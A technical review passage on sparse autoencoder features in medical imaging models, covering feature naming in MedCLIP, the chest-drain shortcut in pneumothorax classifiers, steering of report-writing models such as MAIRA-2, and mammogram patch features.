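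Renzulli and colleagues used a version of MedCLIP that represents each X-ray with 512 numbers. They trained an SAE with an L1 penalty and 8,192 features, 16 for each number, on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. The results below come from the October 2025 version of the paper. In that version, 30% of the features were dead, about 16 were active on an average image, and the SAE explained 98% of the variance.

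MedCLIP's developers had also trained it on CheXpert, so these results don't show whether the features would work on X-rays from another hospital. Renzulli and colleagues list this as an open question.

### Entropy as a measure of monosemanticity

CheXpert has 14 labels, such as edema (here, fluid in the lungs) and pneumothorax. The researchers calculated the correlation ρ between each feature's strength and each label, on a set with 200 images per label. They then converted feature i's correlations into shares and computed the entropy of those shares:

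$$p_{ij} = \frac{|\rho_{ij}|}{\sum_k |\rho_{ik}|}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{ij} \log_2 p_{ij}$$

Entropy ranges from 0 for a feature that correlates with only one label to log₂ 14, or about 3.81, for one that correlates equally with all 14. It averaged 2.25 for the SAE features and 2.38 for the 512 numbers in the raw embedding.

Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of labels, which is 4.8 for the SAE and 5.2 for the raw embedding. The average SAE feature is still spread over nearly five labels. The small improvement over the raw embedding is also slightly overstated, because the researchers chose this SAE from several for having the lowest entropy on the same images.

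Dead features complicate the average, since a feature that never activates has no correlation with anything. The October 2025 version doesn't explain how the average treats them. If they counted as zero, the live features would average about 3.2, which is worse than the raw embedding. (A feature unrelated to every label would score about 3.4, because chance makes some correlations larger than others.)

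Entropy also measures something slightly different from monosemanticity. Suppose a feature responds only to pacemakers. It might correlate 0.4 with CheXpert's "Support Devices" label, 0.2 with an enlarged heart and 0.1 with edema, because people with pacemakers often have heart disease. Its entropy would be 1.38, equivalent to 2.6 labels, even though it responds to only one kind of object. If all three correlations were ten times smaller, the entropy would be the same, so a feature can have low entropy while barely correlating with any label. And a feature that responds equally to pacemakers, drains and feeding tubes could have an entropy close to 0, because all three are labeled "Support Devices".

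An alternative that doesn't use disease labels is to compare, with one another, the images that activate a feature. The project's public code, EIDOSLAB's *MedSAE*, includes a script for computing such a score, but the paper doesn't report the score.

### The 21 names

To name a feature, Renzulli and colleagues gave 30 X-rays to the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, Google's medical image-text model. Half were those that activated the feature most, and half came from the middle of its activation range. This is better than using only the strongest examples, as SAE-Rad did.

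MedGemma then received the name with 60 X-rays, 30 that activated the feature and 30 that didn't, and judged which ones matched it. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Twenty-one distinct names reached at least 70%, compared with two for the raw embedding.

The SAE's 21 usable names cover 0.26% of its 8,192 features, a smaller share than two out of 512 (0.39%). The SAE produced more names because it had many more features to name, and the removal of duplicates may have hidden others. Still, 21 names are more useful than two for someone who wants a vocabulary of findings.

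Some of the 21 names may have passed by chance. Guessing on 60 images reaches 70% about once in 750 attempts, so if the researchers tested all of the roughly 5,700 live features, about eight would pass by chance. The best name scored 82%, which is much too high to be luck, but 17 of the 21 scored between 70% and 73%.

These are some of the names, slightly shortened:

| Feature | Name | Accuracy |
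|---|---|---|
| 1215 | Severe pulmonary edema, air trapping and subcutaneous emphysema | 82% |
| 876 | Opacified lung fields, from edema or infection | 75% |
| 283 | Severe right pneumothorax, subcutaneous emphysema, multiple lines or tubes | 73% |
| 85 | Diffuse interstitial lung disease with central venous lines | 73% |
| 5616 | Normal X-ray with clear view of lungs, heart and ribs | 72% |
| 1251 | Cardiac device and associated pulmonary edema | 72% |
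| 1266 | Diffuse infiltrates in both lungs with a central line | 70% |

Opacified lung fields look whiter than normal. Fluid, infection and bleeding can all cause this, so the name of feature 876 includes two explanations. Such a feature is useful for describing how the lungs look, but it doesn't identify a disease. It might also respond to an underexposed image or a shallow breath, since both can make healthy lungs look whiter. To rule these out, researchers would need to compare diseased and healthy lungs of similar brightness. The 30 inactive X-rays in the detection test were chosen at random, so a name like "opacified lungs" can score well whatever caused the whiteness.

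The highest-scoring name combines fluid in the lungs, trapped air and air under the skin, which are hardly a single concept. MedGemma may have counted X-rays that showed only one of the three as matches. A feature can therefore get a high detection score even if it is polysemantic or its name is partly wrong.

Several features have nearly the same name, such as "pulmonary edema with cardiomegaly" and "cardiomegaly with pulmonary edema". *Auditing Clinical Concept Fragmentation in Sparse Medical Vision–Language Representations* measures how many features each clinical concept is effectively spread across. The figure was 76.9 in a baseline dictionary for MIMIC-CXR, and 22.3 after the researchers trained the features to align with concepts from the reports. Spreading a concept across features makes auditing harder, because someone who deletes the one feature named "pneumothorax" may leave many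 others that carry the same information.

### Why names join diseases to devices

Four of the 21 feature names include both a disease and a device. The simplest explanation is that each of these features responds to both, since an L1 penalty favors merging findings that usually occur together. MedCLIP may also have made the two hard to separate, if its embedding changes in much the same way for a drain as for a collapsed lung.

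But a feature that responds to only one of the two can also get a joint name. If most patients with a certain device also have a certain disease, most of the X-rays that activate a device feature will show the disease too. MedGemma receives whole X-rays with no marking of which part activated the feature, so its description may well mention both. The instructions encourage this by giving opacities and "consistent positioning of medical devices" as examples of shared concepts and asking for the most specific description possible.

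A name that joins two concepts is sometimes appropriate. Bouzid and colleagues found a feature in MAIRA-2 named "Detecting changes post chest tube removal, particularly pneumothorax assessment". Radiologists look for a pneumothorax after a chest tube is removed, so the name describes a single clinical question. MAIRA-2 also processes text, where that question can appear as one phrase, whereas in an image the tube and the collapsed lung are separate objects.

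### The chest-drain confounder

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a drain, which is usually easier to see on an X-ray than the edge of the collapsed lung.

Imagine 1,000 X-rays, of which 100 show a pneumothorax. Of those 100, 80 also show a drain, as do 45 of the other 900. One feature activates on every drain and nothing else. Its correlation with pneumothorax is

$$\frac{80 \times 855 - 45 \times 20}{\sqrt{125 \times 875 \times 100 \times 900}} \approx 0.68$$

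Now imagine a second feature that responds to the collapsed lung itself. It's imperfect, but it works equally well with and without a drain:

| X-rays | Number | Drain feature active | Lung feature active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax and drain | 80 | 80 | 56 |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| Drain, no pneumothorax | 45 | 45 | 1 |
| Neither | 855 | 0 | 26 |
| Correlation with pneumothorax | | 0.68 | 0.68 |

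The correlations are equal, but the features would have different consequences in a hospital. The drain feature misses all 20 patients without a drain, the ones who may still need treatment. Even so, it would have an AUROC of 0.875 as a pneumothorax classifier.

A wrong name could also score well on a detection test. Suppose MedGemma labeled the drain feature "pneumothorax" and then identified pneumothorax perfectly in every X-ray. It would find one in 64% of the X-rays that activate the feature and in 2% of those that don't. With equal numbers of each, the wrong name would score 81%, only one point below the best name in MedSAE.

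Only the 20 pneumothoraces without a drain and the 45 drains without a pneumothorax can show whether a feature responds to the pneumothorax or the drain. To find such cases, researchers need to know which X-rays contain drains. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) points out that CheXpert has no drain label, so that study's researchers trained a drain detector. Its AUROC was 0.84 on 60 test images, so they kept only its most confident predictions.

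### Classifiers that relied on drains

Real classifiers have behaved somewhat like the drain feature. The best-known evidence is in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), which examined John Zech's reproduction of CheXNet, a chest X-ray classifier, trained on the NIH's public dataset. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. He then labeled the drains in the test set and found them in 80% of the pneumothorax cases.

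The model's overall AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87. It was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Since 0.77 is well above chance, the model had learned something about the lungs too, but the overall score does not show how much worse the model was for untreated patients.

Later studies found the same pattern elsewhere. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports lower performance on CheXpert and the NIH dataset after excluding X-rays with drains. In *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, CheXNet did poorly on pneumothoraces without tubes and improved as the share of cases with tubes rose. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that drains also explained much of the difference in performance between male and female patients. The difference was statistically significant with the natural distribution of drains, but not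 after the researchers balanced that distribution.

Image-text models also have this problem. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) compared six of them, including MedCLIP. All except CXR-CLIP did better on pneumothoraces with drains than on those without, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a score that combines precision and recall. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a case in which a model reported a pneumothorax that wasn't there. When the researchers asked for evidence, its answer mentioned the chest drain.

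Pedersen and colleagues tested linear probes on MedCLIP's image encoder and found a much smaller gap, with an AUROC of 0.840 for X-rays with drains and 0.812 for those without. However, they seem to have compared the pneumothorax cases that had drains with only those other X-rays that also had drains. Since every X-ray in that group has a drain, drains can't help a model tell which ones show a pneumothorax. A feature that detected only drains would score 0.5 in both groups and show no gap.

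Pedersen and colleagues' drain labels are also unreliable. An automatic detector found drains in 46% of the test X-rays without a pneumothorax, which seems far too many. It also missed some drains. When the researchers checked five images themselves, they found drains in three that were labelled as having none.

The shortcut depends on the training data. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* describes models whose developers excluded images with drains and marked the location of each pneumothorax. The models reached AUROCs above 0.94, so a model can learn to detect a pneumothorax without using a drain as a cue.

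### Using device features to correct a classifier

The most direct test of device features comes from the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to find the drain shortcut and then trained a classifier to avoid it.

They deliberately made the problem extreme. Each of their 1,152 training X-rays from CheXpert showed either both a pneumothorax and a drain or neither, so a classifier could get every training case right by detecting only drains. The test set had 100 patients, 25 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain. The main measure was worst-group accuracy, the classifier's lowest accuracy across these four groups.

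The researchers trained a TopK SAE with 12,288 features on Rad-DINO's patch embeddings. They selected the 120 that best separated the training X-rays with a pneumothorax from those without. They then showed Claude Opus 5.5 five X-rays for each feature, with the most active patches highlighted, and had it rate how likely the feature was to represent a tube or drain. It gave 24 features high ratings, including one that followed the oblique line of a drain across the lung.

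The highlighting removes some of the ambiguity in MedSAE's feature names. A MedSAE feature describes the whole image, so its activation doesn't show whether it responds to the tube or to the lung beside it. A patch feature has a location, so one that activates along a tube is much more likely to represent the tube, though this isn't conclusive because a patch embedding can also contain information from the rest of the image.

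Under a second set of instructions, which didn't mention drains, Claude looked for anything that wasn't itself evidence of a pneumothorax. It selected 38 features, including ones for drains, ECG leads, text printed on the image and the image border. An SAE is useful here because it lets an auditor find shortcuts without having thought of them beforehand.

Fel and colleagues used the selected features to score each X-ray on how likely it was to contain a drain (or, with the second set, any shortcut). They then calculated up to eight directions in the embedding that separated the high-scoring X-rays from the low-scoring ones. As a check, they computed a single drain direction from labeled images. Its projection onto the eight directions had a length of 0.98 out of a possible 1, whereas eight random directions would give about 0.10. The features with drain-like names could therefore be used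 to find the drain information in Rad-DINO.

The last step was to train a linear classifier with a penalty for using those directions. In its simplest form, the penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_{r} (w \cdot v_r)^2$$

where w is the classifier's list of weights and each v_r is one of the directions. If the penalty reaches zero, moving the embedding along any of those directions no longer changes the diagnosis.

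Without the penalty, the classifier's worst-group accuracy was 33.3%. Training it on a balanced mixture of the four groups raised this to 56.0%, and several versions with the penalty matched or exceeded that. The device features were therefore useful for improving the classifier.

The result does not yet support clinical use. With 25 patients in each group, the difference between 33.3% and 56.0% is about six patients. A coin flip would score around 50% in every group, so even the balanced classifier was barely useful for the group where it was least accurate.

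The method also relied on drain labels. Claude never saw them, but the researchers used them to balance the 600 X-rays from which they calculated the directions, and to choose the settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images. A hospital that didn't already suspect drains couldn't do either step.

Simpler methods can find the same shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the pneumothorax cases by their embeddings using k-means, a standard clustering method that needs no drain labels. Drains were present in 17% of the cases in the cluster with many errors, compared with 84% in the cluster with few. A radiologist looking through them would have had a good chance of noticing the difference. SAE features can give more detail, such as where the drain is and which other cues accompany it, and Fel and colleagues used that detail. But their experiment tested only features for devices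 and other shortcuts. The lung-field features in MedSAE have had no comparable test, so it is unclear whether any of them would help find an untreated pneumothorax.

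## Reading and steering a model that writes radiology reports

The features in the last two sections came from image encoders. In July 2025, Bouzid and colleagues at Microsoft Research published a study of features from MAIRA-2, a model that writes radiology reports. Their study is the closest medical counterpart to the original SAE studies, because the part of MAIRA-2 they examined is a language model with 7 billion parameters.

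A small number of features had clear names, such as chest tubes and a winding aorta. Steering MAIRA-2 with these features changed its reports in unintended ways more often than in the intended way.

### The SAE inside MAIRA-2

An encoder and a small adapter network convert each X-ray into 1,369 tokens, which the language model processes along with text. The input can include a side view, the previous X-ray and its report, and the reason for the examination. Bouzid and colleagues took embeddings from layer 15 of the language model's 32 layers, because earlier studies had suggested that abstract concepts are most prominent near the middle.

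The average examination had 3,358 tokens, mostly from images. The researchers removed the prompt's fixed wording and kept only the last token of each image. Each token in MAIRA-2 can draw only on the tokens before it, so the last is the only one of an image's tokens that can reflect the whole X-ray. In one example, this cut 4,348 tokens to 176.

The researchers kept 34.7 million tokens, or about 219 per examination. At most three of those 219 came from images, so more than 98% of the SAE's training data was text. Text tokens can still carry information about the X-ray, since MAIRA-2 computes their embeddings partly from the image tokens that precede them. But the text also included the radiologist's findings section, so the researchers were studying MAIRA-2 as it processed a finished report that already described most of what the image showed.

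The researchers trained a Matryoshka SAE with 16,384 features, of which an average of 256 were active on each token. A dictionary four times as large reconstructed the embeddings better, but naming its features would have required many more requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The researchers report in the appendix that they accidentally reversed the sizes of the Matryoshka groups during training, so the innermost group, which should be small, had 8,192 features instead of 1,024. They say this seems to have made the features slightly less interpretable, but they don't expect it to change the steering results much.

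### Naming 16,299 features

For each feature, GPT-4o received 50 text extracts. Half came from tokens where the feature was inactive, and half from the strongest tenth of its activations. Each extract ran from the start of the input to 100 characters past the relevant token, which the researchers marked with double brackets. A placeholder replaced each image.

GPT-4o also ran the detection test, on up to 200 extracts from other patients. The feature was inactive in half of these, where possible, and the active extracts came from the strongest fifth of activations. The scores therefore don't show whether a feature's name also fits its moderate activations.

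Almost every feature had enough examples for this test. Only 288 of the 16,384 features (1.8%) had a detection F1 above 0.75, and 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5. These proportions are more informative than a handful of good examples. Few earlier SAE studies had scored nearly every feature.

The main text gives F1 scores of 0.96 for a feature about placing or removing chest tubes, 0.89 for one about a winding or calcified aorta, and 0.93 for one about the use of the word "however". The table below uses the appendix's scores for these features, which are slightly lower. The last column shows how many tokens in a random sample of 500,000 activated each feature.

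| Feature name, shortened | F1 | Active tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical clips | 0.96 | 416 |
| Chest tube placement or removal | 0.94 | 1,365 |
| Image placeholder in double brackets | 0.91 | 5,185 |
| Use of "however" | 0.88 | 660 |
| Winding or calcified aorta | 0.86 | 11,796 |
| Findings reported by telephone | 0.86 | 999 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.84 | 5,922 |
| Findings without comparison to earlier images | 0.79 | 98,759 |

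Most of the poor names were vague. Seventeen features shared the name "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings", with an F1 of 0.50. Another feature was active on 99.3% of tokens, and its name scored 0.40. A feature for a raised hemidiaphragm (one half of the diaphragm) scored 0.97 but was active on only 159 of the 500,000 tokens. The test probably had fewer than 20 active examples left after the researchers divided the data by patient and took the strongest fifth.

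Among the 61 features whose names scored above 0.85, the researchers counted seven apparent repetitions, including two features for atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung. As with MedSAE, deleting a correctly named feature might leave the same information in another.

### What an F1 of 0.75 means

Suppose GPT-4o sees 100 extracts in which a feature is active and 100 in which it isn't. Using the feature's name, it correctly identifies 90 of the active ones but also flags 50 inactive ones. Its score is

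$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}} = \frac{180}{180 + 50 + 10} = 0.75$$

Answering "yes" every time would score 0.67, so this is only a modest improvement on having no name. Many of the features that score between 0.5 and 0.67 may have names no better than those of features below 0.5.

A correct name can still score low if it is too narrow. One that identified 30 of the 100 active extracts, with no false alarms, would score only 0.46. But Bouzid and colleagues found that recall was consistently higher than precision, so the usual problem was that names were too broad.

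Balanced tests also hide how rare features are. With 256 of 16,384 features active at a time, the average feature is active on 1.6% of tokens. Suppose a feature is active on 2% of 10,000 samples, and GPT-4o makes errors at the same rates as before:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active (200) | 180 | 20 |
| Feature inactive (9,800) | 4,900 | 4,900 |

Only 180 of the 5,080 flagged samples, about 3.5%, are correct. The name may still describe what the strongest activations have in common, but it would be almost useless for finding the feature in ordinary reports. The researchers suggest using inactive extracts that closely resemble the active ones, which would make the test harder.

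### Image content or report wording

The features for "however" and for "possible" or "possibly" clearly reflect how radiologists write. The pleural effusion feature is harder to interpret. It might activate because MAIRA-2 detects fluid in the X-ray, because the previous report mentioned an effusion, or because the word "effusion" has just appeared in the current report. The extracts would be similar in all three cases, and GPT-4o would probably give the feature the same name.

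Two features show how little the naming procedure could reveal about images. GPT-4o named both after the image placeholder in double brackets, and they scored 0.91 and 0.88. But MAIRA-2 never received those brackets, which the researchers had added to show GPT-4o where to look. The names mean only that the features activate on image tokens. Since each examination had one to three images, a random sample of 500,000 tokens should contain roughly 2,300 to 6,900 image tokens. The two features were active on 5,185 and 5,661 tokens, so they may just mark the end of an image.

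Features that activate on image tokens are the most likely to record what an X-ray shows, but GPT-4o had no access to the X-ray. The researchers added the radiologist's findings to each extract as a description of the image. This didn't increase the number of interpretable features, perhaps because many extracts already contained part of the findings.

Researchers could directly test whether the effusion feature responds to the image by keeping the text the same and substituting another patient's X-ray. If the feature stayed equally active, it would be responding to the words. They could also check whether it activates before the word "effusion" appears or only afterwards. Bouzid and colleagues did neither, so their feature names are evidence that MAIRA-2 represents the vocabulary of radiology, but only weak evidence about what it detects in images.

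Rewording a question can flip a medical model's answer. *PSF-Med* (2026) used an SAE to study why this happens in MedGemma. The researchers chose layer 17 because it best predicted the flips, so an SAE from the middle of a medical model may well include features for phrasing that affect a diagnosis.

### Steering the reports

Steering tests the features more directly. Bouzid and colleagues hoped it might eventually stop MAIRA-2 from mentioning findings it gets wrong or inventing notes about calling another doctor, or make the model describe devices in more detail.

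They added ten times a feature's direction to the embedding of every token in both the prompt and the report, and also tried subtracting the same amount. They chose ten after trying values from 1 to 100. If each direction has length one, as is usual, the added vector is a large change, about 45% of the length of an average embedding.

The researchers steered 67 features on 7,906 examinations. To find a best case, they chose features with high detection scores and added some that were often active, so the average feature in the SAE would probably do worse.

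GPT-4o compared each steered report with the unsteered one and scored the intended and unintended changes from 0 to 1. Scores above 0.1 counted as changes. For a typical feature, about 35% of reports did not change by this standard. The highest share of reports with only the intended change was 11.3%, for a feature that describes clear lungs. Unintended changes were usually more common than intended ones. For the features named after rib fractures, scoliosis and telephone calls, more than half of the reports had only unintended changes, and almost none had the intended change.

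Steering can be dangerous even when it makes the intended change. In one example for the clear-lungs feature, the original report described a new opacity in the right lung that might be pneumonia. Steering changed this to "The lungs are clear," although the X-ray was the same. GPT-4o gave the result a perfect score of 1.0 for the intended change and 0 for side effects.

Throughout the evaluation, GPT-4o compared two generated reports without checking either against the X-ray or the radiologist's report, so its scores measure control over the text, not its accuracy. With a threshold as low as 0.1, adding a harmless remark about lung volume can count as a side effect, just as inventing a collapsed lung can.

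### An added effusion and a missing telephone call

In the researchers' example for the pleural effusion feature, the original report described a patchy opacity at the base of the left lung, possibly a developing infection, and stated that there was no effusion. The steered report added a small left pleural effusion and said the opacity might reflect atelectasis, although infection remained possible.

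GPT-4o scored the intended change at 1.0 and side effects at 0.2. Atelectasis often accompanies an effusion, so the researchers reasonably attribute the second change to a correlation in the data. But the leading explanation had shifted from infection to a partly collapsed lung, which would matter a great deal to a doctor. Across all examinations, steering this feature produced both intended and unintended changes in 27.4% of reports.

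A feature that reliably removed false pleural effusions would be more useful than one that adds effusions, because many models already report effusions that aren't there. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) tested six image-text models, including GPT-5.1, on chest X-rays. Pleural effusion was the second most frequently invented finding, at 28.2%, just behind lung opacity.

The telephone feature was named "Immediate notification of findings by telephone upon discovery". Radiologists often call the treating doctor about an urgent finding and record the call in the report. The original report described an unchanged right pleural effusion with a catheter in place, and no pneumothorax. The steered version added a small pneumothorax on the right, an effusion on the left and "tips in the esophagus", but didn't mention a telephone call. GPT-4o scored the intended change at 0.1 and the side effects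 at 0.7.

The feature might represent findings urgent enough for a radiologist to phone someone about, such as a new pneumothorax or a misplaced tube. GPT-4o would then have named the feature after the sentence that usually follows such findings in a report. One example can't establish this, but researchers could count the findings that steering added across all 7,906 reports and check whether urgent ones were unusually common.

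Other examples are harder to explain. Steering the scoliosis feature changed a normal report to one describing calcified lymph nodes, "known sarcoidosis" and wires from earlier chest surgery, but not scoliosis. Subtracting the pacemaker feature left the pacemaker in the report and removed a comment about calcification of the aorta. A feature's name can therefore predict where it is active, with an F1 of 0.90 for scoliosis and 0.85 for pacemakers, but be of little use for predicting what happens when someone changes it.

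### Possible explanations

The researchers suggest several possible causes for the poor results but can't tell which is responsible. The features may not be properly separated, so one direction contains parts of several concepts. MAIRA-2 may also represent some concepts in ways a single direction can't capture. Or the steering may have been too crude, since it changed every token by the same amount, including tokens unrelated to the finding.

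The measurement may be part of the problem. Adding an effusion feature should have no effect on a report that already describes effusions on both sides, and subtracting it should have no effect on a patient without one, yet both would count as failures to produce the intended change. The measurement can also overstate unintended changes. If the original report says only "No significant interval change" and the steered report describes the heart and lungs in detail, GPT-4o may count all the extra detail as side effects.

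Among 50 features with high detection scores, those that were active more often tended to produce more intended changes (rank correlation 0.40). The researchers think this may be because MAIRA-2 learns common concepts better. The intended effects of adding a feature and of subtracting it had a correlation of 0.90, which the researchers take as a sign that the features behave roughly linearly well below their normal range. An alternative explanation is that almost every report discusses common topics, such as changes since the last X-ray, so the model has something to alter in either direction.

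Bouzid and colleagues didn't report the effect of adding a random direction of the same length. Without this control, it is unclear how many of the side effects came from the chosen features and how many would follow from any change of that size.

### Controls in later steering studies

Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, showed why such controls matter. They calculated a steering direction without an SAE, by subtracting a model's average embedding for one set of examples from its average for a contrasting set, such as statements that a patient does or doesn't have pneumonia. They then asked three models whether children's chest X-rays showed pneumonia.

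With a fixed threshold for answering "yes", steering with the pneumonia direction raised MedGemma's F1 from 0.576 to 0.868. But a direction calculated from "yes" and "no" answers unrelated to pneumonia raised it to 0.873. When the researchers chose a threshold for each condition on separate images, the unsteered model scored 0.891 and the model steered toward pneumonia scored 0.885. Steering had only made MedGemma more likely to answer "yes". In another model, CheXOne, the results at the fixed threshold were within or close to the range for random directions.

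The third model, NV-Reason, did improve after this correction, from 0.769 to 0.862 with the direction from text and 0.873 with one calculated from X-rays. However, the test set had 390 X-rays with pneumonia and 234 without, so answering "yes" every time would score the same 0.769 as the unsteered model. The steered versions still wrongly reported pneumonia in about 40% of the normal X-rays.

Steering has also failed when signals inside a model distinguished hallucinated answers from correct ones. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), steering medical language models with such signals did not reduce hallucinations.

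### Removing invented comparisons

Models trained on radiology reports often compare an X-ray with an earlier one they never received. In *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove these comparisons. They started with pairs of reports that differed in whether they mentioned the patient's history. A language model sorted the findings into classes such as "improved" and "worsened". The researchers calculated a direction for each class and combined the directions so that most of the medical content would cancel out, leaving the style of comparison.

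In the BiomedGPT model, steering with a direction that separated style from content reduced a classifier's score for invented comparisons from 0.237 to 0.189 and raised macro-F1 for 14 findings from 0.224 to 0.321. A simpler direction that didn't separate the two barely reduced the comparisons and lowered macro-F1 to 0.172. This supports the view that a steering direction can contain clinical information beyond what its name describes.

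The size of the improvement in macro-F1 is doubtful. In one condition with a listed steering strength of zero, both measures of invented comparisons matched the baseline to four decimal places, yet macro-F1 was 0.295. Much of the gain may therefore have come from something other than steering. Some steered reports also lost real content, and one omitted the pacemaker leads and enlarged heart that the unsteered report had described.

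The method had no effect on LLaVA-Med, which used no comparison phrases in the first place, so there was nothing to remove. Li and colleagues suggest that models are harder to steer when they feed image tokens into a language model along with the text, as LLaVA-Med does. But MAIRA-2 does this too, and it responded readily to steering. In one of Bouzid and colleagues' best examples, steering with the feature for "findings without comparison" removed every reference to the earlier X-ray and changed nothing else.

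### Choosing features by their effects

Bouzid and colleagues chose features with clear names and then tested their effects. Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) reversed this order in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*. They trained SAEs on three report-writing models and selected about 500 features per layer whose average activation differed most between reports with many errors and reports with few. Next, they deleted each feature separately while the model wrote reports on 100 X-rays. They listed a feature for suppression if deleting it reduced errors, and for boosting if deleting it increased them.

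When writing new reports, the system sets the first group of features to zero and doubles the second. It decodes the edited and unedited features and adds a fraction of the difference to the original embedding:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\big(\mathrm{decode}(z') - \mathrm{decode}(z)\big)$$

Here z is the original list of feature strengths and z′ is the edited list. Subtracting the two decoded versions cancels the SAE's reconstruction error. This method is also much gentler than the one used on MAIRA-2. Doubling an inactive feature leaves it at zero, so the system can strengthen or weaken concepts already active on a token, but it doesn't force an effusion feature into every token.

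The researchers measured errors with GREEN, a language model that compares a generated report with the radiologist's. The average GREEN score rose for all three models: from 27.7 to 28.8 for RadVLM, from 28.5 to 31.4 for LLaVA-Rad, and from 22.3 to 24.9 for CheXOne. These gains were statistically significant. For RadVLM, however, the total number of significant errors on 3,314 X-rays also rose:

| Type of error | Before | After | Change |
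|---|---|---|---|
| Missing finding | 7,888 | 7,234 | −654 |
| False finding | 5,305 | 6,417 | +1,112 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 | +168 |
| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 | +72 |
| False or missing comparison | 265 | 202 | −63 |
| Total | 15,379 | 16,014 | +635 |

The GREEN score can rise even when errors increase because it divides the number of correct findings by the total number of correct findings and errors. Suppose a report has three correct findings and seven errors, for a score of 0.30. Steering recovers one missing finding, which removes an error, but adds two false findings. The report now has four correct findings and eight errors, and its score rises to 4/12, or 0.33.

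Nooralahzadeh and colleagues describe the result as more complete reporting with some repeated template phrases, and note that a hospital could use weaker steering to get fewer false findings. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the findings. A missed pneumothorax may be worse than two unnecessary comments about atelectasis, but the totals don't distinguish between them.

Feature selection may also be less precise than it looks. In one layer of RadVLM, deleting a feature reduced severity errors for 450 of the 500 candidates and increased them for only 14. It seems unlikely that all 450 features cause such errors. If the unsteered model happened to make unusually many severity errors on those 100 X-rays, almost any disturbance would have seemed to help. Deleting randomly chosen features on the same X-rays would show how much of the effect was due to chance.

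The results were better on IU-Xray, a separate collection that the researchers hadn't used to train the SAE or choose the features. With the same settings, RadVLM missed 850 fewer findings. Other kinds of error still rose by 137 overall, but total errors fell by 713, so the features were useful outside the dataset that produced them.

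## Mammograms: lesions, background and breast implants

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. A screening examination usually includes two images of each breast. Radiologists look mainly for masses and for small calcium deposits called calcifications. In some public collections, radiologists have drawn a box around each finding. Researchers can use these boxes to check whether a feature is active in the right part of an image, which wasn't possible with the mostly text-based features of MAIRA-2.

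Two 2025 studies trained SAEs on mammogram patches. The first examined classifiers for masses and calcifications, and the second tried to explain predictions of future breast cancer.

### Features with a location

In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) studied Mammo-CLIP, a foundation model trained on mammograms and their reports. Its image encoder converts a mammogram of 1520 × 912 pixels into a grid of 48 × 29 patches, each with an embedding of 2,048 numbers. Nakka's SAE takes each patch's embedding as a separate input and has 16,384 features. A feature's strengths across the grid form a map of where it is active, slightly blurred because each embedding also reflects the area around its patch.

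The images came from VinDr-Mammo, a Vietnamese collection of about 20,000 mammograms from 5,000 patients. Nakka examined a "pretrained" and a "fine-tuned" classifier for masses, and another of each for suspicious calcifications. The pretrained classifiers are linear probes on Mammo-CLIP's embeddings, while training the fine-tuned ones also changed the encoder. Replacing the embeddings with the SAE's reconstructions lowered AUROC by less than 2% for all four. With the reconstructions, the fine-tuned classifiers scored 0.979 for calcification and 0.855 for mass, and the pretrained ones scored 0.933 and 0.763.

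### Keeping and deleting the top features

Nakka ranked the features by their average strength in images with a finding, and separately in images without it. For feature i and class c, the score is

$$\bar z_i^{(c)} = \frac{1}{|D_c|\,N} \sum_{x \in D_c} \sum_{j=1}^{N} z_i(x_j)$$

where D_c is the set of images in the class, N is the number of patches in an image, and z_i(x_j) is the feature's strength on patch j.

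The paper then combined the top k features from both rankings and tested the combined list in two ways. One test kept only these features and set all others to zero, and the other deleted these features and kept the rest. Keeping the top ten nearly restored the original AUROC in several cases, and deleting more than ten caused a sharp drop.

The classifiers depend on something in these short lists of features. But each classifier answers a yes-or-no question with one layer of weights, so it needs only one direction in the 2,048-dimensional embedding. A few features can supply that direction whether or not they match anything a radiologist would recognize. Deleting the most active features also removes a large part of the embedding, which might harm the classifier whatever those features represent. Deleting randomly chosen features that are about equally active would be a good control, but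 the paper doesn't include it.

### Overlap with marked lesions

Nakka also checked whether the ten highest-ranked features for each finding were active in the right place. The method marks the strongest 5% of each feature's map, draws boxes around the marked areas, and compares them with the radiologists' boxes. A box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with a radiologist's box is at least 0.25. IoU is the area that two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. At this threshold, two boxes of equal size need to share only 40% of their area. At 0.5, a common threshold in object detection, they would need to share two thirds.

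Average precision summarizes the results on a scale from 0 to 1, and missed lesions and false boxes both lower it. The last column below gives the mean of Nakka's ten published values.

| Classifier | Best feature | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Calcification, fine-tuned | 0.278 | 0.107 |
| Calcification, pretrained | 0.085 | 0.033 |
| Mass, fine-tuned | 0.316 | 0.168 |
| Mass, pretrained | 0.053 | 0.028 |

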